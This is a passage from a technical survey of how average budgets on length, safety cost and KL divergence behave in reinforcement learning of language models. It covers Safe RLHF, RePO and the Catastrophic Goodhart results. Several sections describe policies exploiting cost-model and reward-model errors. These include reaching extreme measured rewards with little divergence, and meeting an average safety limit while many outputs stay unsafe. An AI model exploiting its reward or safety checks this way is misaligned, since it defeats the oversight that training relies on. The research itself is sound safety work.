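Nano's long outputs were much rarer than in the worst case. With a mean of 3,070 tokens, Markov's inequality gives a limit of at most 17% of outputs reaching 18,096 tokens, and only 1% of Nano's did. But long outputs were more common than they would be for a model with the same mean and a constant chance of stopping after each token. Such a model would reach 18,096 tokens about 0.3% of the time and the cap about once in two billion outputs, while Nano reached the cap about once in 1,700.

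Some outputs evidently become less likely to stop as they get longer. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) found this pattern in models that read long documents as images. For one DeepSeek model, outputs still unfinished after 256 tokens ran for another 1,200 on average, and those unfinished after 8,000 tokens ran for another 3,500. If the chance of stopping were constant, the two averages would be the same. For three other models, the longest tenth of outputs contained 51% to 61% of all output tokens.

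Output lengths also vary by use. According to *SnowballCost* (2026), the 99th percentile is below 4,000 tokens in public collections of ordinary chat and between about 15,000 and 22,000 in collections of long-form writing and reasoning, with maxima of roughly 34,000 to 88,000. Lengths can be far more uneven for agents, which work through a task in many messages. *Roller* (2026) examined 23,235 agent messages and found that the median reasoning text had 182 characters and the longest had 238,626. The 8% of messages with more than 4,000 characters held 91.7% of the text.

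### Loops and outputs that never finish

Many of the longest outputs end in loops. Of the 31 outputs that reached the cap in Chen's study, 25 ended in text that repeated exactly, and four of those repeated a single token.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues studied looping in models' outputs on AIME problems. They counted an output as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When the program always picked the most probable token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of outputs and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. Most models looped more on harder problems, and one small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

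One cause they propose is that a useful next step can be harder to learn than a repetition. Suppose the training texts take a useful step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time, but the model has not learned which of five possible steps is the useful one. It then gives each step a probability of 14% and the restatement 30%. If the most probable continuation is always picked, the output will restate the fact, and the same choice will come up again. Each repetition also raises the probability the model gives to repeating, which fits with a chance of stopping that falls over time.

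Sampling tokens more randomly removed most loops, but small models still wrote longer outputs than the larger models whose text they were trained on. Pipis and colleagues conclude that randomness reduces looping but does not correct the learning errors that cause it.

Rare loops have little effect on an average budget. If one output in a thousand runs to 65,536 tokens, those outputs add about 66 tokens to the mean, or about 3% of a 2,000-token budget. The multiplier can offset that by making the other outputs slightly shorter.

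Length and repetition don't always go together. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes an output that became highly repetitive within 636 tokens. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), a model working on clinical cases used all 8,192 tokens it was allowed without returning an answer in 36.5% of runs on one task and 47.5% on another. When it did answer, the visible text was typically about 100 characters long. Nearly all the unfinished runs left no text to inspect. The 14 with text contained coherent analysis that broke off mid-sentence, but they are too few to show what happened in the rest.

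### The case for a shared budget

A shared budget leaves more tokens for the hard problems that need them. If a limit on each output were low enough to save many tokens, the model could not solve some of those problems.

Liu and colleagues' comparison with L1-Exact, a method that trains a model to write outputs of a target length, offers some support. L1-Exact produced similar mean lengths on all four benchmarks, from 3,734 tokens on MATH to 4,138 on AIME, and averaged 44.6% accuracy. LACONIC, with a budget of 2,000 tokens, averaged 50.3% and used 37% fewer tokens. How the methods divided tokens among the benchmarks cannot fully explain the difference in accuracy, because on AIME they used about the same number of tokens and LACONIC solved 34.8% of the problems, compared with 22.0% for L1-Exact.

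The argument is weaker if the extra tokens go to problems that the model fails anyway. In Chen's data, the median wrong answer from Nano had 9,924 tokens and the median right answer 1,833. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found two groups of outputs from another model on hard problems. Those under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, and those between 10,000 and 25,000 were right 0.6% of the time. This doesn't prove that length causes errors, since a problem that is too hard can produce both a long output and a wrong answer.

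Nohara and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of length, because they trained the same base model with different length penalties. On AIME 2024, one version averaged about 6,600 tokens and solved 24.7% of problems, while the version without a penalty averaged over 12,000 and solved 19.5%. In many of their settings, accuracy rose with mean length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. With longer outputs, the most common answer to a problem was right more often, but more of the individual outputs gave a different answer.

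Moderately long outputs still seem worth the tokens they use. Chen calculated how lower caps would have affected the outputs already collected. A cap of 8,192 tokens, less than three times Nano's mean, would have removed 4.6% of its right answers and saved 11.6% of its tokens. A cap of 16,384 would have removed 0.5% of the right answers and saved 2.8% of the tokens. On problems of this difficulty, letting outputs run to several times the mean gains some right answers, but letting them run beyond five times gains almost none. An average budget cannot separate these two cases, so developers also use hard caps.

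### Delays from a few long outputs

Even when total token use stays within budget, a single long output can delay the whole batch, because in the common synchronous form of reinforcement learning each update waits for the last output to finish. *Seer* (2025) found that the phase in which only the longest outputs are still running can take nearly half of all generation time. Outputs to the same prompt also tend to have similar lengths, so one hard prompt can produce a whole group of long outputs.

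A few such outputs are enough to cause the delay. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) estimates that a batch of 128 contains 2.8 extremely long outputs on average. In the datasets *APRIL* (2025) examined, more than half of outputs ended within a few thousand tokens, but some came close to the 32,768-token limit, leaving processors idle until those outputs finished.

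*RollPacker* (2025) reduces the waiting by moving prompts with very long outputs to a separate, later batch. This cut the longest output in the other batches by a factor of up to 8.9. The postponed outputs still have to be generated, and the sorting could disturb a multiplier that is adjusted according to each batch's mean length, because the multiplier would fall during the short batches and rise after the long one.

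The same wait can occur outside training, when a model answers requests. In Chen's test of Llama-3.3-70B, the first 14,989 requests took 31 minutes and the last 11 took almost 40 more. The six outputs that reached the cap made up only 4% of all tokens, so the mean would have been about 26 tokens lower without them.

Chen had also planned to test a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B. It finished 4,354 of its 15,000 outputs within twelve minutes, then slowed to about 1.2 per minute. After three hours it had completed 4,565. The rest would have taken several more days, so Chen stopped the run and dropped the model from the study. Chen did not inspect its outputs for loops.

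## Can a model meet an average safety limit while many of its outputs are unsafe?

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that met its average safety limit even though nearly half of its outputs were unsafe. Harm scores, unlike lengths, can be negative, so very safe outputs can offset unsafe ones in the average. How much they offset depends partly on the scale of the scores, which is largely arbitrary.

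### How Safe RLHF limits harm

Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' method, learns what is helpful and what is harmful from separate human judgments. Annotators label each output as safe or unsafe, and a safe output must pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then compare different outputs for the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, they can judge a detailed answer more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

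The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harm comparisons train a cost model. Both rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. For harm, it sets the probability that annotators find output a more harmful than output b at

σ(C(a) − C(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the costs C to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary output that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Unsafe outputs should count as more harmful than this one and safe outputs as less harmful, so the cost model learns to give positive costs to unsafe outputs and negative costs to safe ones. On test data, the sign of the cost matched the safety label for 96% of outputs in the first round of training and for about 85% in the next two.

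The policy then maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit, which was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. Dai and colleagues made the limit adjustable to control how often harmful outputs occur. However, because costs can be negative, lowering the limit on expected cost does not by itself cap the share of outputs that are harmful.

The multiplier responds to a moving average of the cost model's scores. If J is the amount by which this average exceeds the limit, the update is

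λ ← λ · exp(α · λ · J)

where α is a step size. With λ = 1, α = 0.01 and an average 5 below the limit, the new multiplier is e^(−0.05), or about 0.95. Under this rule λ can shrink towards zero but never reach it. Each policy update gives the reward a weight of 1 / (1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ / (1 + λ), so cost counts as much as reward when λ is 1 and a tenth as much when λ is 0.1.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model that follows instructions. According to their annotators, the share of harmful outputs fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Unsafe outputs can therefore fall sharply under an average limit, but other parts of the training also changed between rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful outputs, and added those prompts to the training set. Each round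 also used a new cost model.

Newer methods still limit expected cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does so without retraining the language model. It fits the multiplier on a small calibration set and uses the combined score to guide generation. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues for controlling the whole distribution of costs instead.

### Safety compensation

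Peng and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the average limit with two prompts. The output to the first has a cost of −10 and the output to the second has a cost of +5, where a cost above zero means the output is unsafe. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although one of its two outputs is unsafe. The unsafe output's cost could double to +10 and the model would still meet the limit. They call this offsetting of unsafe outputs by safe ones "safety compensation". They call a model "expected safe" if its mean cost is at most zero and "critically safe" if no output has a cost above zero.

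Peng and colleagues selected three sets of prompts to see how this affects training. Alpaca-7B's mean cost was above zero on the first set, close to zero on the second and below zero on the third. On the third set, the model met the average limit before any safety training, even though nearly half its outputs were unsafe. They then fine-tuned the model with Safe RLHF and with their own method, repeating the training with five random seeds and counting the unsafe outputs in each batch of 128. In the last steps of training, about a third of each batch (roughly 43 outputs) was still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few outputs with their own method.

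An average limit can leave so many unsafe outputs in place because the multiplier λ falls when the mean cost is below the limit. Suppose a prompt has a helpful but unsafe output with reward 3 and cost +5, and a refusal with reward 0 and cost −10. At λ = 1, the score r − λC is −2 for the unsafe output and 10 for the refusal, so training favors the refusal. If other prompts keep the mean cost low enough for λ to fall below 0.2, where the two scores are equal, training favors the unsafe output. At λ = 0.1, for example, the unsafe output scores 2.5 and the refusal scores 1.

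*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also shows that mean cost can be a poor guide to how harmless a model's outputs are. A model trained only for reward, without a cost model, had a mean cost of −0.57, which would satisfy a limit of zero. Its outputs won 60.7% of harmlessness comparisons with the starting model. Models trained with Safe RLHF and with the paper's own method had nearly identical mean costs, −2.97 and −3.03, but won 76.5% and 82.1% of these comparisons.

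### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues' remedy is Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost C with its positive part, max(C, 0), so that safe outputs can no longer offset unsafe ones. They prove that requiring these positive parts to average zero is equivalent to requiring every output to be safe. This is the zero-mean-excess exception described earlier.

Take a batch with costs of −10, −6, −4 and +5. The mean is −3.75, so under Safe RLHF this batch pushes the multiplier down. The mean of the positive parts is 5/4 = 1.25, so under RePO the penalty weight goes up. The update is

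λ ← min(λ + α · mean of max(C, 0), λmax)

With α = 0.1, the step size used for Alpaca-7B, λ rises by 0.125. It can never fall.

For the policy step, RePO divides the batch in two:

- For each safe output, with C ≤ 0, the objective is the reward term alone.
- For each unsafe output, with C > 0, it is (reward term − λ · cost term) / (1 + λ).

The program adds up both groups, divides by the batch size and updates the policy. Training does not reward making a safe output even safer, so it does not directly push a cost of −1 down to −10.

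RePO has to divide the batch because the policy update uses advantages, which measure an output against what a second network predicted for it. An output with a cost of +5 where the prediction was +8 has a cost advantage of −3. Taking the positive part of the advantage would treat this output as harmless, so RePO sorts outputs by the cost itself. The cost term for unsafe outputs still uses the advantage, so an unsafe output that is less harmful than predicted can become more probable, at least until the prediction becomes more accurate.

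The penalty weight λ also differs in theory from an ordinary multiplier. The usual results about multipliers assume that some policy can bring the constrained quantity strictly below its limit. No policy can do that here, because the limit is zero and the mean of the positive parts cannot be negative. Peng and colleagues therefore only let λ increase, and their equivalence proof lets it grow without bound. In training, they cap it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for an unsafe output.

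### What remained unsafe

Peng and colleagues tested the finished models on prompts they had not used in training. The table gives each model's mean cost and the share of its outputs with a cost of zero or less, both according to the cost model released with Safe RLHF. It also gives the change in mean reward, their measure of helpfulness, and the share of outputs that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged safe. SACPO, another method based on an average safety limit, trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages, without reinforcement learning.

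| Starting model | Method | Mean cost | Safe by cost model | Change in reward | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | – | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | −0.19 | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | – | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 | 45.91% |
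| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | +2.90 | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 | 68.60% |

The clearest example is Llama3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF. Its mean cost was −6.92, well below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its outputs were unsafe. The safe outputs must have averaged below about −9 to offset the unsafe ones. Every unsafe output could have had a cost almost 30 higher, and the model would still have met the limit.

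RePO reduced the share of unsafe outputs to 8.5% for Llama3.2-3B and 3.9% for Alpaca-7B, with slightly higher rewards than the starting models. On Alpaca-7B, its mean cost was only 1.35 below Safe RLHF's, but it had fewer than half as many unsafe outputs. The remaining unsafe outputs still broke a limit that was meant to apply to every output.

The true share of unsafe outputs may be higher, because this test uses the same cost model as training, and a policy can learn to exploit that model's errors. GPT-4o judged 28% of RePO's outputs unsafe for Alpaca-7B and 31% for Llama3.2-3B. Part of the difference from the cost model's figures comes from the prompts, since GPT-4o judged outputs to different requests, some of them malicious. The two judges also rank the other methods differently, with the cost model rating Safe RLHF safer than SACPO on Alpaca-7B and GPT-4o rating it less safe.

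The results of the comparison with Safe RLHF support the positive part, but they don't show exactly how much of the improvement it caused, because other settings differed too. Peng and colleagues consider the comparison a test of the positive part alone, since that is the main difference between the algorithms. For Alpaca-7B, however, they compared RePO with a model that Dai and colleagues had trained and released. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both models themselves, but the policy's learning rate was two and a half times as high for RePO.

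### Why the scale of the cost model matters

In Peng and colleagues' example, an output with a cost of −10 more than offsets one with a cost of +5. That would be reasonable if the first output prevented twice as much harm as the second caused, but the cost model doesn't measure harm that way.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes for reward models. Dai and colleagues' safety labels fix the position of zero, but they don't establish how much harm a given distance from zero represents. A difference of 10 between two outputs' scores means the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that annotators would call the higher-scoring one more harmful. Annotators may be that certain even when the outputs differ only moderately in harm.

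The distances between costs also depend on training. If annotators always agree about a pair, the fit keeps improving as the two costs move apart, so something else has to limit the gap. Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on large scores in the second and third rounds but not in the first, so a cost of −3 may represent different degrees of safety in different rounds.

Turning comparisons into amounts requires choosing a scale. *UtilityBench* (2026), which estimates the costs of different errors from comparisons, states the scale it chose. It applies the exponential function to the fitted scores and sets the median cost at 2, so the costs range from 0.07 to about 105.

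Whether a model meets an average limit can depend on the scale used for the costs. The next table shows the costs −10 and +5 on three scales. All three keep the outputs in the same order and each output on the same side of the border between safe and unsafe.

| Scale | Safe output | Unsafe output | Border | Mean | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score C | −10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | Yes |
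| Exponential, e^C | 0.00005 | 148.4 | 1 | 74.2 | No |
| Between 0 and 1, σ(C) | 0.00005 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.497 | Yes, narrowly |

Half the outputs are unsafe on every scale, but the model's average cost is well below the limit on one scale, far above it on another and almost exactly at it on the third. Requiring every cost to be at or below the border gives the same result on all three. RePO's target therefore doesn't depend on the scale, although how fast its penalty grows does.

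### A cost model trained on labels alone

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons can even cause a safe output to be scored as unsafe. When annotators compare two safe outputs, the Bradley–Terry model favors a higher cost for the slightly more harmful one. A prompt with k outputs has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the ratio of comparisons to labels grows with k. In the paper's example, one safe output has a fixed cost of −0.9, and every comparison is between it and a slightly more harmful output that is also safe. With five outputs, which give ten comparisons and five labels, the second output's best-fitting cost is about +0.1, which counts as unsafe.

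This example does not match the training objective that Dai and colleagues published. Their objective includes the labels of both outputs in each comparison, so an output's label counts once for every comparison it appears in. With equal numbers of labels and comparisons, the best-fitting cost c solves σ(c) = 1 − σ(c + 0.9), which gives c = −0.45. The comparisons still move the output towards the border, but not across it.

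Pandit and colleagues also tested the cost models by having human experts review Safe RLHF's outputs to 1,000 prompts. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model marked 786 outputs as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86, so it marked as unsafe at least 628 outputs that the experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to sensitive words. For example, a reply about picking locks that recommended calling a locksmith received a cost of 0.80.

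These figures are hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results. In their work, a Safe RLHF cost model rated 91% of a Safe RLHF model's outputs as safe, compared with 9% here. The prompts were different, and Pandit and colleagues' collection includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, but this may not fully explain such a large difference.

They trained their replacement cost model on labels alone, fine-tuning the last six layers of a Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 prompt–output pairs that people had labeled safe or unsafe. The model produces a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for outputs more likely to be unsafe. XSTest is a benchmark of 450 prompts, some harmful and some harmless but containing alarming words. On it, Safe RLHF's outputs scored 0.91 when the replacement model classified them, 0.89 when people did, and 0.07 when Safe RLHF's own cost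 model did.

With scores between 0 and 1, a very safe output can no longer lower the mean without limit, and Markov's inequality applies again. How much this helps depends on the limit on the mean. Pandit and colleagues count scores below 0.5 as safe. If the limit on the mean were also 0.5, half the outputs could score 1 as long as the other half scored 0. A limit of 0.05 would allow at most 10% of outputs to score 0.5 or more.

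The method also replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty weight. With d as the limit on the mean, training maximizes

E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − d, 0)

This formula resembles RePO's, but it takes the mean of the costs and then the positive part, while RePO takes the positive part of each cost and then the mean. For costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, RePO gives a penalty of 2.5λ and this formula gives none. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)" and argue that a limit on every output would make training brittle.

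They therefore certify only the mean cost. By their theorem, if no reward exceeds R in absolute value and λ is at least R / ε, the best policy's mean cost is at most d + ε. (The proof assumes that the expected reward is not negative. If rewards can range from −R to R, the same argument requires λ to be at least 2R / ε.) With R = 10 and ε = 0.05, λ would have to be at least 200. In practice they use a moderate value. When they tried λ = 30, all the outputs they plotted scored below 0.5, but helpfulness dropped considerably.

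In Pandit and colleagues' tests, the trained model did better than Safe RLHF. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, their cost model rated 14 of the trained model's outputs unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. Human judges compared the two models' outputs on 1,172 prompts and found the trained model's less harmful on 677 and Safe RLHF's on 455, with 40 ties. Because both the cost model and the penalty had changed, it isn't clear which change caused the improvement, and Pandit and colleagues leave that question to future work.

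### High confidence about the mean

Safe RLHF estimates the mean cost from samples, so a finished model may exceed even its average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, involves setting some prompts aside, training a model on the rest and then deciding whether to release it.

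Training uses a deliberately pessimistic limit. Instead of the mean cost alone, the mean plus K standard deviations must stay within the limit, where K depends on the desired confidence and the amount of data. The program then scores the trained model's outputs to m of the reserved prompts and computes an upper bound on the true mean:

sample mean + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution. At 90% confidence with a large sample, t is about 1.28. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

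Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model whose mean cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, for example 10%. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts resemble the reserved ones. The first assumption can fail when very high costs are rare, because the sample may not contain any. In 30 trials with δ = 10%, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just below the 10% bound.

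A model can pass this test with half its outputs unsafe. Suppose half the outputs have a cost of +9.79 and half have a cost of −10.21, and a sample of 4,000 has the same split. The mean is −0.21 and the standard deviation is 10, so the upper bound is −0.21 + 1.28 × 10 / √4,000, or about −0.01. The test correctly concludes that the mean is below zero. With a larger sample, the model could pass with a mean even closer to zero.

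The pessimistic limit used in training restricts the spread of costs a little. If the mean plus K standard deviations is within the limit, every output over the limit is more than K standard deviations above the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1 / (1 + K²) of outputs can be that far above it. With Chittepu and colleagues' formula, a batch of 128 outputs and 4,000 reserved prompts, K is about 0.5 at 90% confidence, so up to 80% of outputs could exceed the limit. In the models they trained, 97% to 99% of outputs scored as safe, but the theorem does not guarantee any minimum share.

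Even the guarantee about the mean depends on where zero falls on the cost model's scale. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used, so a cost of zero need not mark the border between safe and unsafe. If every cost were 5 higher, the model would fit the comparisons equally well, but a policy with a mean of −3 would have a mean of +2 and fail a test it had passed. They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits from 0 to −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. HC-RLHF was therefore better at reaching a low mean on this scale, but for the same reason as before, the scale does not show how harmful an output at any of those limits would be.

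## Does limiting average divergence from a reference model restrain individual outputs?

Limiting average divergence restrains individual outputs only weakly. The usual measure of divergence is an average of logarithms, so a policy can make a rare kind of output millions of times more likely while its average divergence stays small. Developers limit divergence mainly because reward models make errors, especially on text unlike their training data. The divergence is calculated only from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each output, so limiting it requires no reward or cost model.

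### An average of log probability ratios

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from a reference model π₀ is

KL = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

where the outputs y come from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An output that has become twice as likely has a log ratio of 0.69, and one that has become ten million times as likely has a log ratio of 16.1.

Developers usually subtract β · KL from the expected reward, where β serves as the multiplier λ. They can keep β fixed during training or adjust it to hold the KL near a target. Adjusting it turns the penalty into an average budget. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs often subtract a penalty for each token, equal to β times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the trained and reference models. These differences add up to the whole output's log ratio.

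Theoretical work often limits the KL divergence for each prompt separately, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, point out that training in practice also averages over prompts. An average of 0.15 nats could therefore consist of 15 nats on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest. At 15 nats, the trained model could always produce an output that the reference model would produce about once in three million attempts.

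A KL penalty does help prevent a general breakdown of the model's text. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without one. Without any constraint, the reward rose at first, then collapsed as the KL divergence rose sharply. With the penalty, training stayed stable, but the reward levelled off early. Such a breakdown shows up in an average because it affects most outputs, but a change confined to a few outputs may not.

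### From one in a billion to one in a hundred

Suppose the reference model writes a certain class of outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon, once in a billion attempts, and the trained policy writes them once in a hundred. Within the class and outside it, the relative probabilities stay the same. Every output in the class then has a log ratio of log(10,000,000) = 16.12, and every other output has one of log(0.99) = −0.01. The average is

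0.01 × 16.12 + 0.99 × (−0.01) ≈ 0.15 nats

This is the lowest possible KL for such a shift. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) splits the divergence into these two terms and two others, which measure changes within and outside the class and are never negative.

The rarity of the class hardly matters. If the reference model wrote these outputs once in ten billion attempts instead, raising them to 1% would cost only 0.023 nats more. In general, if a class has probability p under the reference model, its probability q under the policy satisfies

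q ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1 / p)

A KL budget therefore limits how often a rare class of outputs can appear, but lowering the class's probability under the reference model from one in a billion to one in a billion billion only halves this bound.

Training may also fail to detect the shift, because it estimates the KL from sampled outputs. A batch of 128 outputs has a 28% chance of containing none from the class. The average log ratio in such a batch is −0.01, which looks like no divergence.

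Whether training produces such a shift depends on the reward. Beirami and colleagues give the known solution for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.1, a class of outputs with a reference probability of one in a billion reaches 1% if its reward is about 1.6 higher than that of all other outputs, and 57% if its reward is 2.1 higher.

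### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL budget can fail completely if the reward has large enough errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it. In the paper, the measured reward is U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the reward model's error.

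Kwa and colleagues' result depends on how quickly large rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They assume that the measured reward U depends only on the finished text and that, under the reference model, U is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any reward M, however high, and any positive KL budget, however small, some policy stays within the budget and has a mean U above M.

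The proof raises the probability that the reward U exceeds t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean reward, since each of those rewards exceeds t, and it adds at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)) nats of divergence from the reference model. When U has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

Suppose that, under the reference model, the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t of 1 or more. The mean reward is 1.5, and rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their probability to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, as before, and lifts the mean to about 16.5. The policy could reach about the same mean with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats by instead raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, raising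 the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1% would give a KL divergence of almost 10 nats.

A second theorem shows that if the true value V is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero from the reference model has nearly the same mean true value as that model. So as the KL budget shrinks, the measured reward can grow without limit while the mean true value ends up no higher than the reference model's.

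The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL would grow, which might bring real improvement. If training holds the KL at a target, they expect little or no improvement, but they support this with a simplified example rather than a proof. They also show that the KL penalty can work when V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The true value then grows without limit as β approaches zero.

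### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

If output length is capped, rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many possible outputs and therefore a highest reward. The practical question is whether rewards look heavy-tailed over the range they cover.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens could fit either kind of tail. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards, and the best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That sequence was extremely improbable under the chat model, so using it in 1% of outputs would raise the average divergence by about 13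 nats and the mean reward by only 0.02.

Samples of this size provide little evidence about one-in-a-billion outputs. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with simulations that select the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates. With one heavy-tailed error distribution, the selected candidate's true value was still rising at 512 candidates, although theory implies it must eventually fall back to the average. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

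Light tails do not guarantee a good result either, because errors may depend on the true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true value V is normally distributed and the errors are normal with mean zero, but only outputs whose true value lies within one standard deviation of the mean have any error. Extremely high measured rewards then come almost entirely from error, so as measured reward rises, the average true value levels off at one standard deviation above the mean. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why earlier researchers saw true performance fall under heavy optimization, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

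An alternative to limiting divergence is to correct the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) confirms that policies trained on an ordinary reward model do much worse without a KL penalty, but finds the penalty unnecessary when the reward model is trained not to overrate unfamiliar outputs.

### Measures that react to large ratios

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

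χ² = E[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) − 1]

In the one-in-a-billion example, outputs in the class have a ratio of ten million and make up 1% of the total, so χ² is about 100,000. A limit on χ² also limits how much the mean measured reward can rise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rise is at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. If that standard deviation is finite, the unlimited form of catastrophic Goodhart is impossible.

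Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, go further and derive a guarantee about the true reward. Let r be the correlation between measured and true reward on the reference model's outputs, and express both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1 / r) · (measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

For r = 0.9 and χ² = 100,000, the theorem guarantees a real improvement only if the measured gain exceeds 138 standard deviations. In the example with tail 1/t³, the gain from 1.5 to 16.5 is about 17 standard deviations, so the theorem does not guarantee any real improvement.

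The chi-squared penalty has a small measured advantage over the KL penalty when developers tune both well. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models on a weak reward model and used a stronger one as the true reward. With the best weight for each penalty, the median true reward was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. It was 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The KL result varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.07 for chi-squared.

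In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Rényi divergences as penalties when rewards have heavy tails. This family of divergences has an order α, and includes KL at α = 1, log(1 + χ²) at α = 2 and, as α grows without limit, the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. Because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the ranking of outputs. Under the KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. With orders from 2 to 10, the scores rose and then levelled off.

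In a second test, the policy searched for token sequences that exploit a reward model's weaknesses. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while a separate reward model's score eventually fell. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 prevented the fall. This suggests that optimization can find extreme rewards that ordinary sampling misses. However, the setup was artificial because the reward model never saw the prompt. The higher orders may also have done better partly because their penalty was stronger overall. Zhang and colleagues used the same weight for every order, and a given policy's Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises.

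### Choosing the best of N samples

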